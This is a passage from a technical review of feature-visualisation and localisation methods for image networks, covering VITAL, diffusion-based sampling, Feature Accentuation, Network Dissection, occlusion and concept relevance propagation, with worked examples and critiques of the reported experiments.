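Strictly, the target limits the number of strongly active positions, not the number of objects. If one large dog's head strongly excites four neighbouring positions in the photographs, four small heads that each excite one position fit the target equally well. Other layers may rule this out, because a channel there that responds to large heads would not match its target. Averaging can also make the target inaccurate. If half the photographs show one object and half show a crowd, the average list describes neither kind of photograph.

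VITAL sorts each channel separately, so its loss for one layer does not capture which channels respond in the same place, unlike the Gram matrices used in texture synthesis. The arrangement of parts depends instead on deeper channels that respond to whole combinations, such as an eye within a face. Görgün and colleagues found that matching early layers alone gave colours and textures, while deeper layers added shapes but also more noise. For ResNet-50, the first and last blocks together were enough for good images, though the final method uses all five.

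The failures fit this account. Görgün and colleagues report trouble with objects that have complex spatial arrangements, such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners. They attribute the unrealistic structure in a visualisation of a Persian cat to the loss of local detail in distribution matching.

### Weighting activations by relevance

Matching all activations would also copy things that merely accompany the feature. If most photographs of birds' beaks include grass, the references contain strong grass activations, and VITAL would draw grass. To avoid this, VITAL multiplies each activation by a relevance score and matches the distribution of these products. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the unit's activation back through the network, dividing it among the inputs according to their contributions. If grass gives an activation of 8 but has no relevance for the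 beak unit, the product is 0, so matching the target does not require grass.

Relevance weighting addresses the problem of irrelevant surroundings more directly than sorting does, but the image can only be as accurate as the relevance scores. Görgün and colleagues use the weighting for intermediate units but not for their main class visualisations.

One test compared synthetic images with the 50 photographs that most excite each of 90 intermediate units in ResNet-50. A VITAL image produced a higher response than one of these photographs in about 56% of comparisons. The figure was 26% for MACO and 31% for the Fourier method, although both are designed to maximise the response. Random crops may explain these lower figures, because with both methods the network received only crops during optimisation but whole images in the test.

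### Results on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

Görgün and colleagues used each method to make three visualisations of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives results for ResNet-50 and for ViT-L-32, a large vision transformer with patches 32 pixels wide. "Accuracy" is how often the visualised network assigns the image to the intended class. FID uses ResNet-50 features in both halves of the table, and lower is better. The last column shows how often CLIP, an image-and-caption model, ranks the intended class first.

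| Network | Images | Accuracy | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | – | – | 69.1% |
| | Fourier method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| | MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| | DeepInversion | 100.0% | 36 | 29.9% |
| | VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| ViT-L-32 | Photographs | – | – | 65.8% |
| | Fourier method | 17.0% | 332 | 10.3% |
| | MACO | 24.9% | 281 | 17.5% |
| | Plug-In Inversion | 100.0% | 270 | 38.5% |
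| | VITAL | 89.6% | 174 | 56.0% |

There is no DeepInversion result for the transformer because that network has no batch normalisation layers. The main results table of the VITAL paper gives transformer FIDs of 147 for VITAL and 2,319 for MACO, computed from the transformer's own features. The gap is much smaller when the FIDs for every method are computed from the same ResNet-50 features.

VITAL's high accuracy on ResNet-50 largely follows from its optimisation target. ResNet-50 ends with global average pooling, so a perfect match of the sorted lists in its last convolutional layer would make every logit equal its mean over the reference photographs. The published probabilities come close to this. For the "tiger" class, photographs gave 0.863 for "tiger" and 0.136 for "tiger cat", while VITAL's images gave 0.861 and 0.138.

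The same applies to FID, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of feature vectors. For ResNet-50, those vectors are the channel averages that VITAL matches, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective. DeepInversion still has the better FID on ResNet-50, but its objective also resembles FID because it matches means and variances over a batch, which allows the images in the batch to differ. When Görgün and colleagues used a batch of one, DeepInversion's FID was 124, about twice VITAL's.

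Another experiment with VITAL shows that FID is a poor guide to legibility here. When VITAL used only five reference photographs, its FID on ResNet-50 improved from 59 to 40, but its CLIP score fell from 66.6% to 57.6%. A larger reference set probably makes each image more typical of its class and the set of images less varied.

The CLIP scores are stronger evidence, because CLIP played no part in making the images. On ResNet-50, it recognised VITAL's images more than twice as often as DeepInversion's and about five times as often as MACO's. But these scores don't measure realism. CLIP's top five predictions included the right class for 92.6% of VITAL's images and 92.2% of the photographs, even though the two sets are easy to tell apart. Görgün and colleagues compare the style of VITAL's images to Manet's paintings.

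Görgün and colleagues suggest that MACO and the Fourier method have low accuracy because their images contain irrelevant features that mislead the network. The mismatch between crops and whole images may also lower their accuracy. When the researchers made MACO's images 1,024 pixels wide instead of 224, its accuracy on ResNet-50 fell from 29.4% to 2.1%. Testing crops of the same size as those in the optimisation would show how much of the gap this mismatch causes.

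No score in the table counts repeated patterns. The only evidence that VITAL reduces repetition is the example images, where MACO and the Fourier method fill the frame with copies and VITAL usually produces one clear object. A better test would be to have people or an unrelated object detector count the objects. Counting peaks in the network's activation maps would be unfair, because VITAL matches those maps.

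### Two studies with people

In the main user study, 58 volunteers completed three tasks. First, they rated from 1 to 5 how well class visualisations fitted a given word. They then rated how well visualisations of intermediate units fitted patches of photographs that strongly excite those units. Finally, they described class visualisations in their own words, and the researchers used a language model to measure how close each description was to the class name.

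In the first two tasks, VITAL received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the third, the descriptions of VITAL's images had a median similarity more than 0.2 higher. At the 5% quantile, similarity was almost 0.5 for VITAL and 0.25 for the others.

The third task is the most convincing, because participants saw neither a label nor a photograph. The design of the second task favours VITAL, because VITAL's images are optimised to resemble the kind of patch that participants compared them with. No task required participants to identify where a unit responds.

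A second study, with 42 participants, does bear on location. It followed the protocol of the occlusion task.

| Images | Four class outputs | Nine intermediate units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

These percentages fit a design with 42 answers per method for the class outputs and 126 for the intermediate units. If so, VITAL led MACO by three answers on the class outputs and eight on the intermediate units. The lead on the intermediate units is about 1.9 standard errors, even if we treat all the answers as independent.

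The study also has no group without visualisations, which matters because people in the pilot study for MACO did well without them. The Fourier method's 87.3% is far above the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues found with similar images, so these questions were probably easier. The results suggest a small advantage for VITAL, but they do not show how much any of the images helped people locate the response.

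### Sampling instead of maximising

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* does not search for a single best image. It argues that the most probable point of a distribution can be very unlike a typical sample. For example, suppose each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224×224-pixel image varies independently around grey, following a bell curve. The most probable image is then uniform grey, but almost every sample is noise. Likewise, the image with the highest regularised response may not be typical of what excites the unit.

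The alternative is to describe how a unit's activity changes the distribution of natural images, $p$. Among all distributions $q$ whose average response $\mathbb{E}_q[a]$ is at least $m$, the method selects the one closest to $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{E}_q[\log(q/p)]$. At the optimum, $\log(q/p) - \beta a$ is the same for every image, where $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. The solution is therefore the distribution given earlier, $q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$, and a larger $m$ requires a larger $\beta$.

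To sample from $q$, the method guides a diffusion model that supplies $p$. At every step, the model estimates the clean image $\hat x_0$ behind the current noisy image $x_i$ and removes a little noise, which gives $x'_{i-1}$. The method then adds a push towards a higher response:

$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} a(\hat x_0),$$

where $\zeta_i$ is a step size. The samples follow $q$ only approximately, because the exact correction depends on quantities that nobody can compute directly. The implementation also turns the push off whenever the response exceeds a chosen cap.

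A diffusion model alone does not change the target. *DEXTER*, for instance, uses one but still maximises the activation.

Sampling can discourage repetition, depending on the guidance strength $\beta$. Suppose that photographs with ten copies of a pattern are a millionth as common as those with one, and that the extra copies raise the response by 9. With $\beta = 1$, guidance multiplies the relative frequency of ten-copy images by $e^9$, or about 8,100, but there is still only about one for every 120 images with a single copy. With $\beta = 2$, the factor is about 66 million and ten-copy images outnumber single-copy images by 66 to 1, so strong guidance brings back the repetition.

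The experiments also changed the response itself. For each feature of DINOv3, the method computes

$$a(x) = 0.3\,\max_{i,j}A_{ij} + 0.7\cdot\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},0)$$

on a grid of 16 by 16 positions. If one position has an activation of 50 and the others 0, the response is 15.1. With ten such positions it is 16.4, an increase of 8%, whereas a plain average would be ten times as high. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that this mixture helps to suppress repetitive textures. Part of any improvement may therefore come from the maximum in this formula and not from sampling.

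### Do the DINOv3 experiments measure localisation?

People and AI models rated only how clearly a set of images showed a shared concept, and the other two measures were automatic scores of image quality. None of the raters had to say which part of an image excited the feature.

The sampled images' advantage in clarity is also less certain than their full-point lead over MACO in the average human scores suggests. On the four-point scale, one person gave the sampled images an average of 3.57 and the MACO images 1.02, while the gap for the other three people averaged only 0.3 points. Both AI raters also preferred the sampled images, by 0.8 and 0.5 points.

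The MACO baseline is doubtful too. The paper expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes a method that optimises pixels directly for 1,000 steps, whereas Fel and colleagues' MACO optimises phases and fixes the magnitudes. If the description is accurate, the high-frequency noise in the baseline images is weak evidence about the published method.

In one example, comparing samples at different activation levels helps separate a tennis-related feature from its surroundings. Samples with low activation showed green surfaces and line markings, often without a ball. As activation rose, a tennis ball appeared consistently and the surroundings became more varied. This suggests that the ball drives the strongest responses, while the court is enough for weaker ones. A single maximised image would probably have shown the ball but not the court.

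### What the photographs contribute

If two images excite a unit equally, the exponential factor in $q$ is the same for both, so

$$\frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)} = \frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)} .$$

When a channel responds equally to birds in the middle and on the left of an image, the diffusion model alone determines how often each position appears in the samples. If birds are in the middle of the training photographs four times as often as on the left, they will be there about four times as often in the samples. When the researchers replaced the ImageNet model with one trained only on faces, one of their quality scores fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and they warn that a narrow prior can distort the explanation.

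Sorting discards the absolute positions of features in VITAL's reference photographs, but the photographs still determine how much of the frame each feature fills and, through the deeper layers, which features appear together. Görgün and colleagues tested this dependence by adding photographs of other classes to the reference set for ResNet-50. With 20 such photographs, the CLIP score dropped from 66.6% to 47.3%, although the network had not changed. ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of the generated images to the intended class, so its accuracy did not reflect the drop.

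For class outputs, VITAL's standard loss does not include the logit or its weights. If someone swapped the final weights for "tiger" and "toaster", the tiger visualisation would stay the same, but the network would classify it as a toaster. The image shows how the earlier layers represent photographs labelled "tiger", not necessarily what raises the "tiger" logit.

Relevance weighting makes the optimisation target depend on the logit again. For the "agaric" class, a kind of mushroom, the standard image shows a whole mushroom. With relevance weighting, mainly the cap and the colour of its spore print remain. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between images that are easy to understand and images that are faithful to the network's reasoning. The stem makes the mushroom easier to recognise, but a viewer would probably be wrong to think the logit detects it. VITAL's opacity mask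 would not reliably correct this mistake, because it marks where the image had to change to resemble the photographs.

An image with a single object makes a direct test easier, because no other copies keep the response high. A researcher can cover the stem, then the cap, and measure the logit each time.

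## Can starting from a real photograph show where the feature is?

A feature visualisation that starts from a photograph keeps most of the photograph's layout, so a viewer can compare the two images and see what the optimiser changed. The changes show where the optimiser could increase the unit's response, which may not be where the photograph already activated the unit. Finding the area that already activated it requires a measurement on the original photograph, such as an attribution map or an occlusion test. The synthetic image can then help show what the unit detects there.

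### Exaggerating a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* starts from a photograph $x_0$ and raises a unit's response while keeping the image close to the original. Earlier attempts with ordinary networks had failed in one of two ways. Strange patterns appeared across the whole picture when there was no constraint, as in the DeepDream images Google researchers published in 2015. With a tight constraint, the response rose but the picture hardly seemed to change, as with an adversarial example.

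The method measures closeness inside the network. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the list of all activations in layer $\ell$, and let $z$ be the Fourier coefficients of the image, which start at those of the photograph. The method looks for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z))\big) - \lambda\,\big\lVert f_\ell\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z))\big) - f_\ell\big(\tau(x_0)\big)\big\rVert .$$

The first term is the unit's response, and the second penalises any difference between the two images in layer $\ell$. The same random transformation $\tau$ acts on both images, so a crop doesn't count as a difference. Each step averages over 16 transformations.

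When $\lambda$ is very small, patterns return across the whole image, because the photograph is only a starting point and adding the unit's pattern wherever it fits increases the objective, as it does when the search starts from noise. When $\lambda$ is very large, the result looks identical to the photograph. At intermediate values, the optimiser exaggerates details already in the photograph.

The transition can be abrupt because the penalty is proportional to distance rather than squared distance. Suppose the penalty applies directly to the pixels in the 12-pixel example. While neuron 6 is active, its weights are −1, 2 and −1, so moving the image by a distance $d$ raises the response by at most $\sqrt{6}\,d$, or about $2.45d$. If $\lambda$ is above 2.45, every change lowers the objective, so the photograph does not change. If $\lambda$ is lower, the optimiser keeps changing the image until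 at least one pixel reaches its limit. A squared-distance penalty would always allow some change, because its slope is zero at the photograph.

Deep units are not linear, so their transition is more gradual. To find the range of $\lambda$ that matters, the researchers accentuated 50 photographs with InceptionV1 and VGG11. The range differed a lot between the networks but much less between photographs, so a researcher can usually set $\lambda$ once for each network.

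### How the penalty decides where changes appear

The layer where the penalty is applied matters as much as the penalty's strength. A penalty on pixels left faint patterns all over the background, while a penalty on an early layer largely confined the visible changes to the relevant object. A penalty on a deep layer brought back distortions, because very different images can produce the same deep activations.

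Pixels are a poor choice because pixel distance gives too little weight to faint stripes. Two plain grey images of $n$ pixels whose brightness differs by $d$ are $d\sqrt{n}$ apart, but an image that alternates between the two greys is only $d\sqrt{n/2}$ from each. The striped image is therefore closer to both plain images than they are to each other. The order is reversed if we compare the responses of an edge detector instead. Away from the ends of the image, the detector $(-1, 2, -1)$ gives no response to either plain image, but a response of $2d$ at every bright stripe. A penalty on a layer of such detectors therefore suppresses faint stripes and allows smooth changes in brightness.

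This makes the image easier to read but harder to use for locating the feature. For the same unit and photograph, the visible changes can spread over the whole image or stay on the object, depending on which layer the researcher penalises. A background that changes little is therefore not good evidence that the unit ignores the background. When the researchers compared layers, they also made each image at six values of $\lambda$ and kept the most natural-looking one, which would tend to favour tidy results.

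The crops affect the layout too. According to *Feature Accentuation*, the original MACO crops were biased towards the centre. The new method places crops uniformly, with sizes from 5% to 99% of the image in the main experiments. With only small crops, tiny hallucinated features appeared throughout the picture. This would be expected if each crop has to excite the unit on its own, although the evidence consists of example images. A mixture of large and small crops gave sharp details with fewer of these fragments.

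They also tried MACO's parameterisation, with the magnitudes fixed at those of the seed photograph instead of an average over many photographs. The results were noisier and had less contrast than those from ordinary Fourier coefficients, probably because MACO constrained the image too tightly.

### A school bus in an iguana

The optimiser can change parts of a photograph that the unit did not respond to. The researchers show this with a photograph of an iguana, which they accentuated towards the class logits that the photograph inhibited most, including "school bus". The optimiser turned parts of the iguana into something like a bus, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original.

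The opposite error is also possible. If part of the photograph already matches the unit's preferred pattern, the optimiser has nothing to improve there and leaves it unchanged. Suppose a 12-pixel photograph is dark except for pixel 3, with a brightness of 1, and pixel 9, with a brightness of 0.3. Suppose also that the optimiser, maximising the channel sum under a weak penalty, brightens pixel 9 fully and starts a new copy at pixel 6. The changes then miss the feature at pixel 3 and wrongly suggest that the photograph had one at pixel 6.

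| Pixel | Brightness in the photograph | Response in the photograph | Change in brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking the three places by how much they change puts them in the reverse of the correct order. A bright pixel with brightness $b$ and dark neighbours gives a response of $2b$ but can brighten by at most $1-b$, so the place with the strongest response in the original photograph changes least.

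### A mask with a common scale

*Feature Accentuation* addresses this by computing an attribution map for the unit on a photograph and using it as an opacity mask for the accentuated image. Such maps are usually scaled separately for each photograph, so that the highest score is fully visible. A photograph of an iguana would then seem to have an important region for "school bus" even if all its scores were tiny. A photograph full of bananas has the reverse problem for "banana", because high scores everywhere leave little contrast.

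The method therefore puts all photographs on one scale. It collects the attribution scores from a large set of photographs and finds two percentiles, $P_1$ and $P_2$. The opacity of a region with score $u$ is

$$N(u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u \le P_1,\\[1ex] \dfrac{u-P_1}{P_2-P_1} & \text{if } P_1 < u < P_2,\\[1ex] 1 & \text{if } u \ge P_2. \end{cases}$$

For example, if $P_1$ is 2 and $P_2$ is 10, a region that scores 6 is half visible. If the highest score in the iguana photograph is 1.5, the mask hides the whole photograph, whereas the usual scaling would make the highest-scoring region fully visible. This mask can show all of a photograph or none of it, unlike Yosinski and colleagues' clipping, which keeps a fixed share of every image.

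The mask gets its information about location entirely from the attribution method. For class logits, the researchers used Grad-CAM, which sums a layer's activation maps, each weighted by its average gradient. For channels in hidden layers, they used the activation map itself. If either map marks the wrong place, the accentuated image inside the mask cannot correct it. The researchers illustrated the scaling with examples but did not measure whether the mask helps people find the right region.

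### Does the network process these images like photographs?

In the earlier layers, ordinary visualisations of a class logit and photographs of the class excite very different units. *Feature Accentuation* repeated this path-similarity test with 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, accentuating each one towards its own class. By this measure, the accentuated photographs were more similar to other photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. The comparison excluded each image's own seed photograph, which would have trivially raised the similarity. Without a penalty, the similarity fell towards that of ordinary visualisations. A very strong penalty kept it high in the early layers but lowered it in the later ones.

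The closest images, which the paper calls "super-natural", may be less remarkable than that name implies. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a part common to its class and an unrelated part of its own, with equal variance. Two photographs of the same class then correlate at 0.5, while the common part alone correlates at about 0.71 with each. An accentuation that weakens the part specific to a photograph would therefore score above the photographs even if it were no better as an explanation.

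Starting from a photograph also keeps the subject in a plausible place, which matters because the test compares activations position by position. Every seed already belonged to the target class, so the test didn't measure how the network processes, for example, a photograph of an iguana optimised towards "school bus".

### An experiment with 50 hidden units

The researchers also tested whether accentuated images help people predict a unit's responses. They chose 50 units in a fairly deep layer of InceptionV1. For each unit, they used the photograph crop that excited it most as the usual explanation. They then chose a target crop from the 1,000 that excited the unit most, picking one as unlike the first crop as possible, judged by that layer's activations. The usual explanation should be least helpful for these targets.

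Participants chose between two new crops. Both resembled the target about equally in that layer, but only one excited the unit. One group saw the target's accentuation, one saw the dataset crop that most excited the unit, and one saw no explanation.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Printed standard error | Units with the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
| Dataset photograph | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
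| Accentuation | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

The paper reports $p = 0.021$ from a two-sample t-test but does not name the two groups. At first sight, that p-value conflicts with the standard errors. Accentuation and dataset photographs differ by 2.5 points, and standard errors of about 5 points in each group would give that difference a standard error of 7.1 and a p-value of about 0.72. Even the 8.1-point lead over no explanation would not be significant.

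The printed errors match the formula for a group whose members each answered one question. With 98 people in the accentuation group,

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.584 \times 0.416}{98}} = 0.0498 .$$

But the experiment had 50 questions. If everyone answered all of them, the standard error in each group would be about 0.7 points, and the difference of 2.5 points would have a p-value of about 0.013. A t-test on people's individual averages would give 0.021 if those averages had a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. That standard deviation is plausible, because chance variation over 50 questions would produce 7.0 on its own. Accentuation's lead over no explanation would have a far smaller p-value, which suggests that the reported test compares accentuation with dataset photographs.

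On that reading, the advantage is real but small for these 50 units. It may not carry over to other units, because people did best with no explanation on 17 of the 50, including ties. The dataset group also had only one photograph to learn from, and the earlier studies found that several help more. Participants didn't have to say where in a crop the unit responded, so the experiment tests only how well the accentuated image explains what the unit detects.

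### Outlining the response on photographs

Researchers can mark locations without any synthesis by using the unit's own activation map. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared such maps with outlines of known things. Their dataset combined photographs in which nearly every pixel had labels for objects, parts, materials or colours, with some further labels for whole scenes and textures. The method works as follows:

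1. Record a channel's activation maps for every photograph.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labels and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area $M$ with the labelled area $L$ for each of 1,197 concepts, adding up over photographs:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|} .$$

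This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match. The threshold comes from the whole dataset, so the marked area can cover much of one photograph and none of another. The common scale in the accentuation mask has the same effect.

Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04. This is a low threshold, because if the marked and labelled areas are the same size, an overlap of less than 8% is enough. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best examples reach only about 0.3 and that few channels pass 0.04.

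However, a channel can have a low ratio even when it responds in the right place. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the channel's marked area covers 0.5%, the ratio cannot exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel is on the concept. For example, a channel that reliably marks dogs' eyes would score poorly as a detector of dogs because the eyes are a small part of the dog.

People found the resulting labels reasonable for deep layers. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 photographs per unit with the most active patches highlighted. For the interpretable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones, partly because the dataset had few suitable names for simple patterns.

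The labels are limited to concepts in the dataset, whereas activation maximisation needs no list of candidate concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) loosens this limit by using segmentation models that can outline things named in free text. But an outline that matches where the unit responds does not show which property of the outlined object activates the unit.

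### A unit can fire away from its cause

In a transformer, a unit may be active far from the part of the image that caused the activation, because every position can receive information from the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a feature in CLIP that they labelled "despair". It was most active on a patch of floor, but an attribution map for that activation marked spilled pills. The feature fired only when the photograph also contained a frowning face.

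Han and colleagues checked such maps with an insertion test, which adds patches back to a blank image. The feature's activation recovered faster when they added patches in order of attribution than in order of how active the feature was at each patch. The gain was modest for features that fire at the patches that cause them to fire. They also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand and found that few in the early layers fired away from their cause, compared with about 14% in layer 22. These counts depend on their judgement, and other transformers may differ.

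*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an even more misleading kind of feature in DINOv2. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the most important features fires nearly everywhere except on the animal. Removing the animal from the photograph also removes the feature's activation in the background. An activation map would suggest that the model relies on the background, but masking parts of the photograph shows that the feature depends on the animal.

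These examples matter for accentuation because it uses activation maps as masks for hidden features. This is a sensible approximation in InceptionV1, but for the "despair" feature, a mask made this way would show the floor and hide the pills.

Small receptive fields do not guarantee good localisation either. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) studied a network that predicts bird attributes from regions only 33 pixels wide. Its predictions were accurate, but the strongest activation lay near the corresponding body part in only 42% to 48% of cases, depending on how the network was trained, and in fewer than 9% for tails and legs. The network may have inferred the colour of a tail from another part of the bird.

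A map can also be correct but incomplete. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can split one object among several features that each respond to a few patches. Someone who sees only one of these features' maps might think the feature detects a distinct part of the object, when the autoencoder created the division.

### Covering parts of the photograph

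Occlusion directly measures how pixels affect a response anywhere in the network. Zhou and colleagues used occlusion maps to measure receptive fields. Unlike a synthetic image, these maps show which part of each photograph excites a channel and how large that region typically is.

They then used the measured fields to cut out the active parts of 60 photographs for each unit and asked crowdworkers to name a common theme. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the cut-outs fitted the theme. Knowing the region where a unit responds therefore helps to name the feature as well as find it.

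Covering small patches can miss a cause that occurs twice, such as a pair of eyes when either eye is enough to produce the response. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues avoided part of this problem by removing whole objects one after another. At each step they removed the object whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, and they stopped when the network changed its answer. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. This shows that beds matter to the "bedroom" output, but not whether the network relies on the headboard, the pillows or the texture of the blanket.

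### Following one channel's share of a prediction

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, extended layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that VITAL uses for its weights. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to the input of unit $j$, and all contributions to $j$ add up to $z_j$, then $i$ receives

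$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ to the chosen output. The extension, concept relevance propagation, sets the relevance of all but one channel in a layer to zero and propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. The resulting map shows which parts of the image contributed to the prediction through that channel.

In a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary attribution map mainly marked the head. Separate maps for each channel located a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel on the head, and two "dots" channels on the body. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature for the prediction, but the ordinary map did not show this because it added all the channels together.

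The method also distinguishes how strongly a channel activates from how much it contributes to the output. Suppose three channels each have an activation of 4, with weights of 0.75, 0 and −0.25 to a class logit. Their relevances are 3, 0 and −1, so equally active channels can support the class, have no effect on it, or count against it. Achtibat and colleagues found this pattern in a VGG-16 network given a photograph of a remote control. Four channels responded to the buttons. Two that respond most strongly to round buttons supported "remote control", one that responds most strongly to keyboard keys counted against it, and channel 446 had no relevance.

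Channel 446 may therefore have responded even if its map is blank. To find what activated it, a researcher has to start the propagation at the channel instead of the class output, as Han and colleagues did for their features. An ordinary visualisation would show the pattern that most activates channel 446 but not whether the network used it for this photograph.

Achtibat and colleagues tested their explanations on a question about location. They trained one of two networks to rely on a black border around the image, then asked people whether the border affected a prediction. With their method, 25 people correctly answered "yes" in 89.1% of cases and "no" in 72.6%, compared with 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM and 53.7% and 49.7% for integrated gradients. The people using their method also saw example photographs for each channel, so the maps may not account for the whole difference. Their explanations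 were the most useful, but people rated them the least clear.

The method is still in use. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies it to single features of sparse autoencoders in self-driving models. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) computes similar maps for DNA sequences, but calls them descriptive and does not claim to control their error rate.

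### What the synthetic image adds

A heat map can mark an area of a photograph without showing what the unit detects there. In one example from *Feature Accentuation*, InceptionV1 classified a barber shop as a truck, and accentuating the "truck" logit turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. In another, a photograph of archery became a chainsaw, with the orange-tipped arrows as its handle and the grey shafts as its blade. A heat map could have marked the curtain or the arrows, but a viewer would have had to guess what the network detected in them.

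These readings are hypotheses, which a researcher can test on the original photographs. If the wrinkles produced the "truck" response, smoothing them should lower the logit more than an equally large change elsewhere in the shop.

Accentuated photographs can also reveal differences between models that ordinary photographs do not. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, used two versions of ResNet-50, one standard and one adversarially trained, to predict the activity of neurons in a macaque's visual cortex. Both predicted the responses to photographs about equally well. The researchers then made 11 versions of each of 10 photographs, designed to raise or lower the response in steps, and showed them to the monkey the next day.

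With the adversarially trained network, the neurons' responses followed the intended steps closely. The average correlation over five recording sites was 0.855, compared with 0.470 for the standard network. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The adversarially trained network's images seemed to emphasise the contours of faces, while the standard network's seemed to emphasise hair and fur. Both networks had fitted the same neurons' responses to photographs, so the difference emerged only when the images changed in the direction important to each network's predictions.
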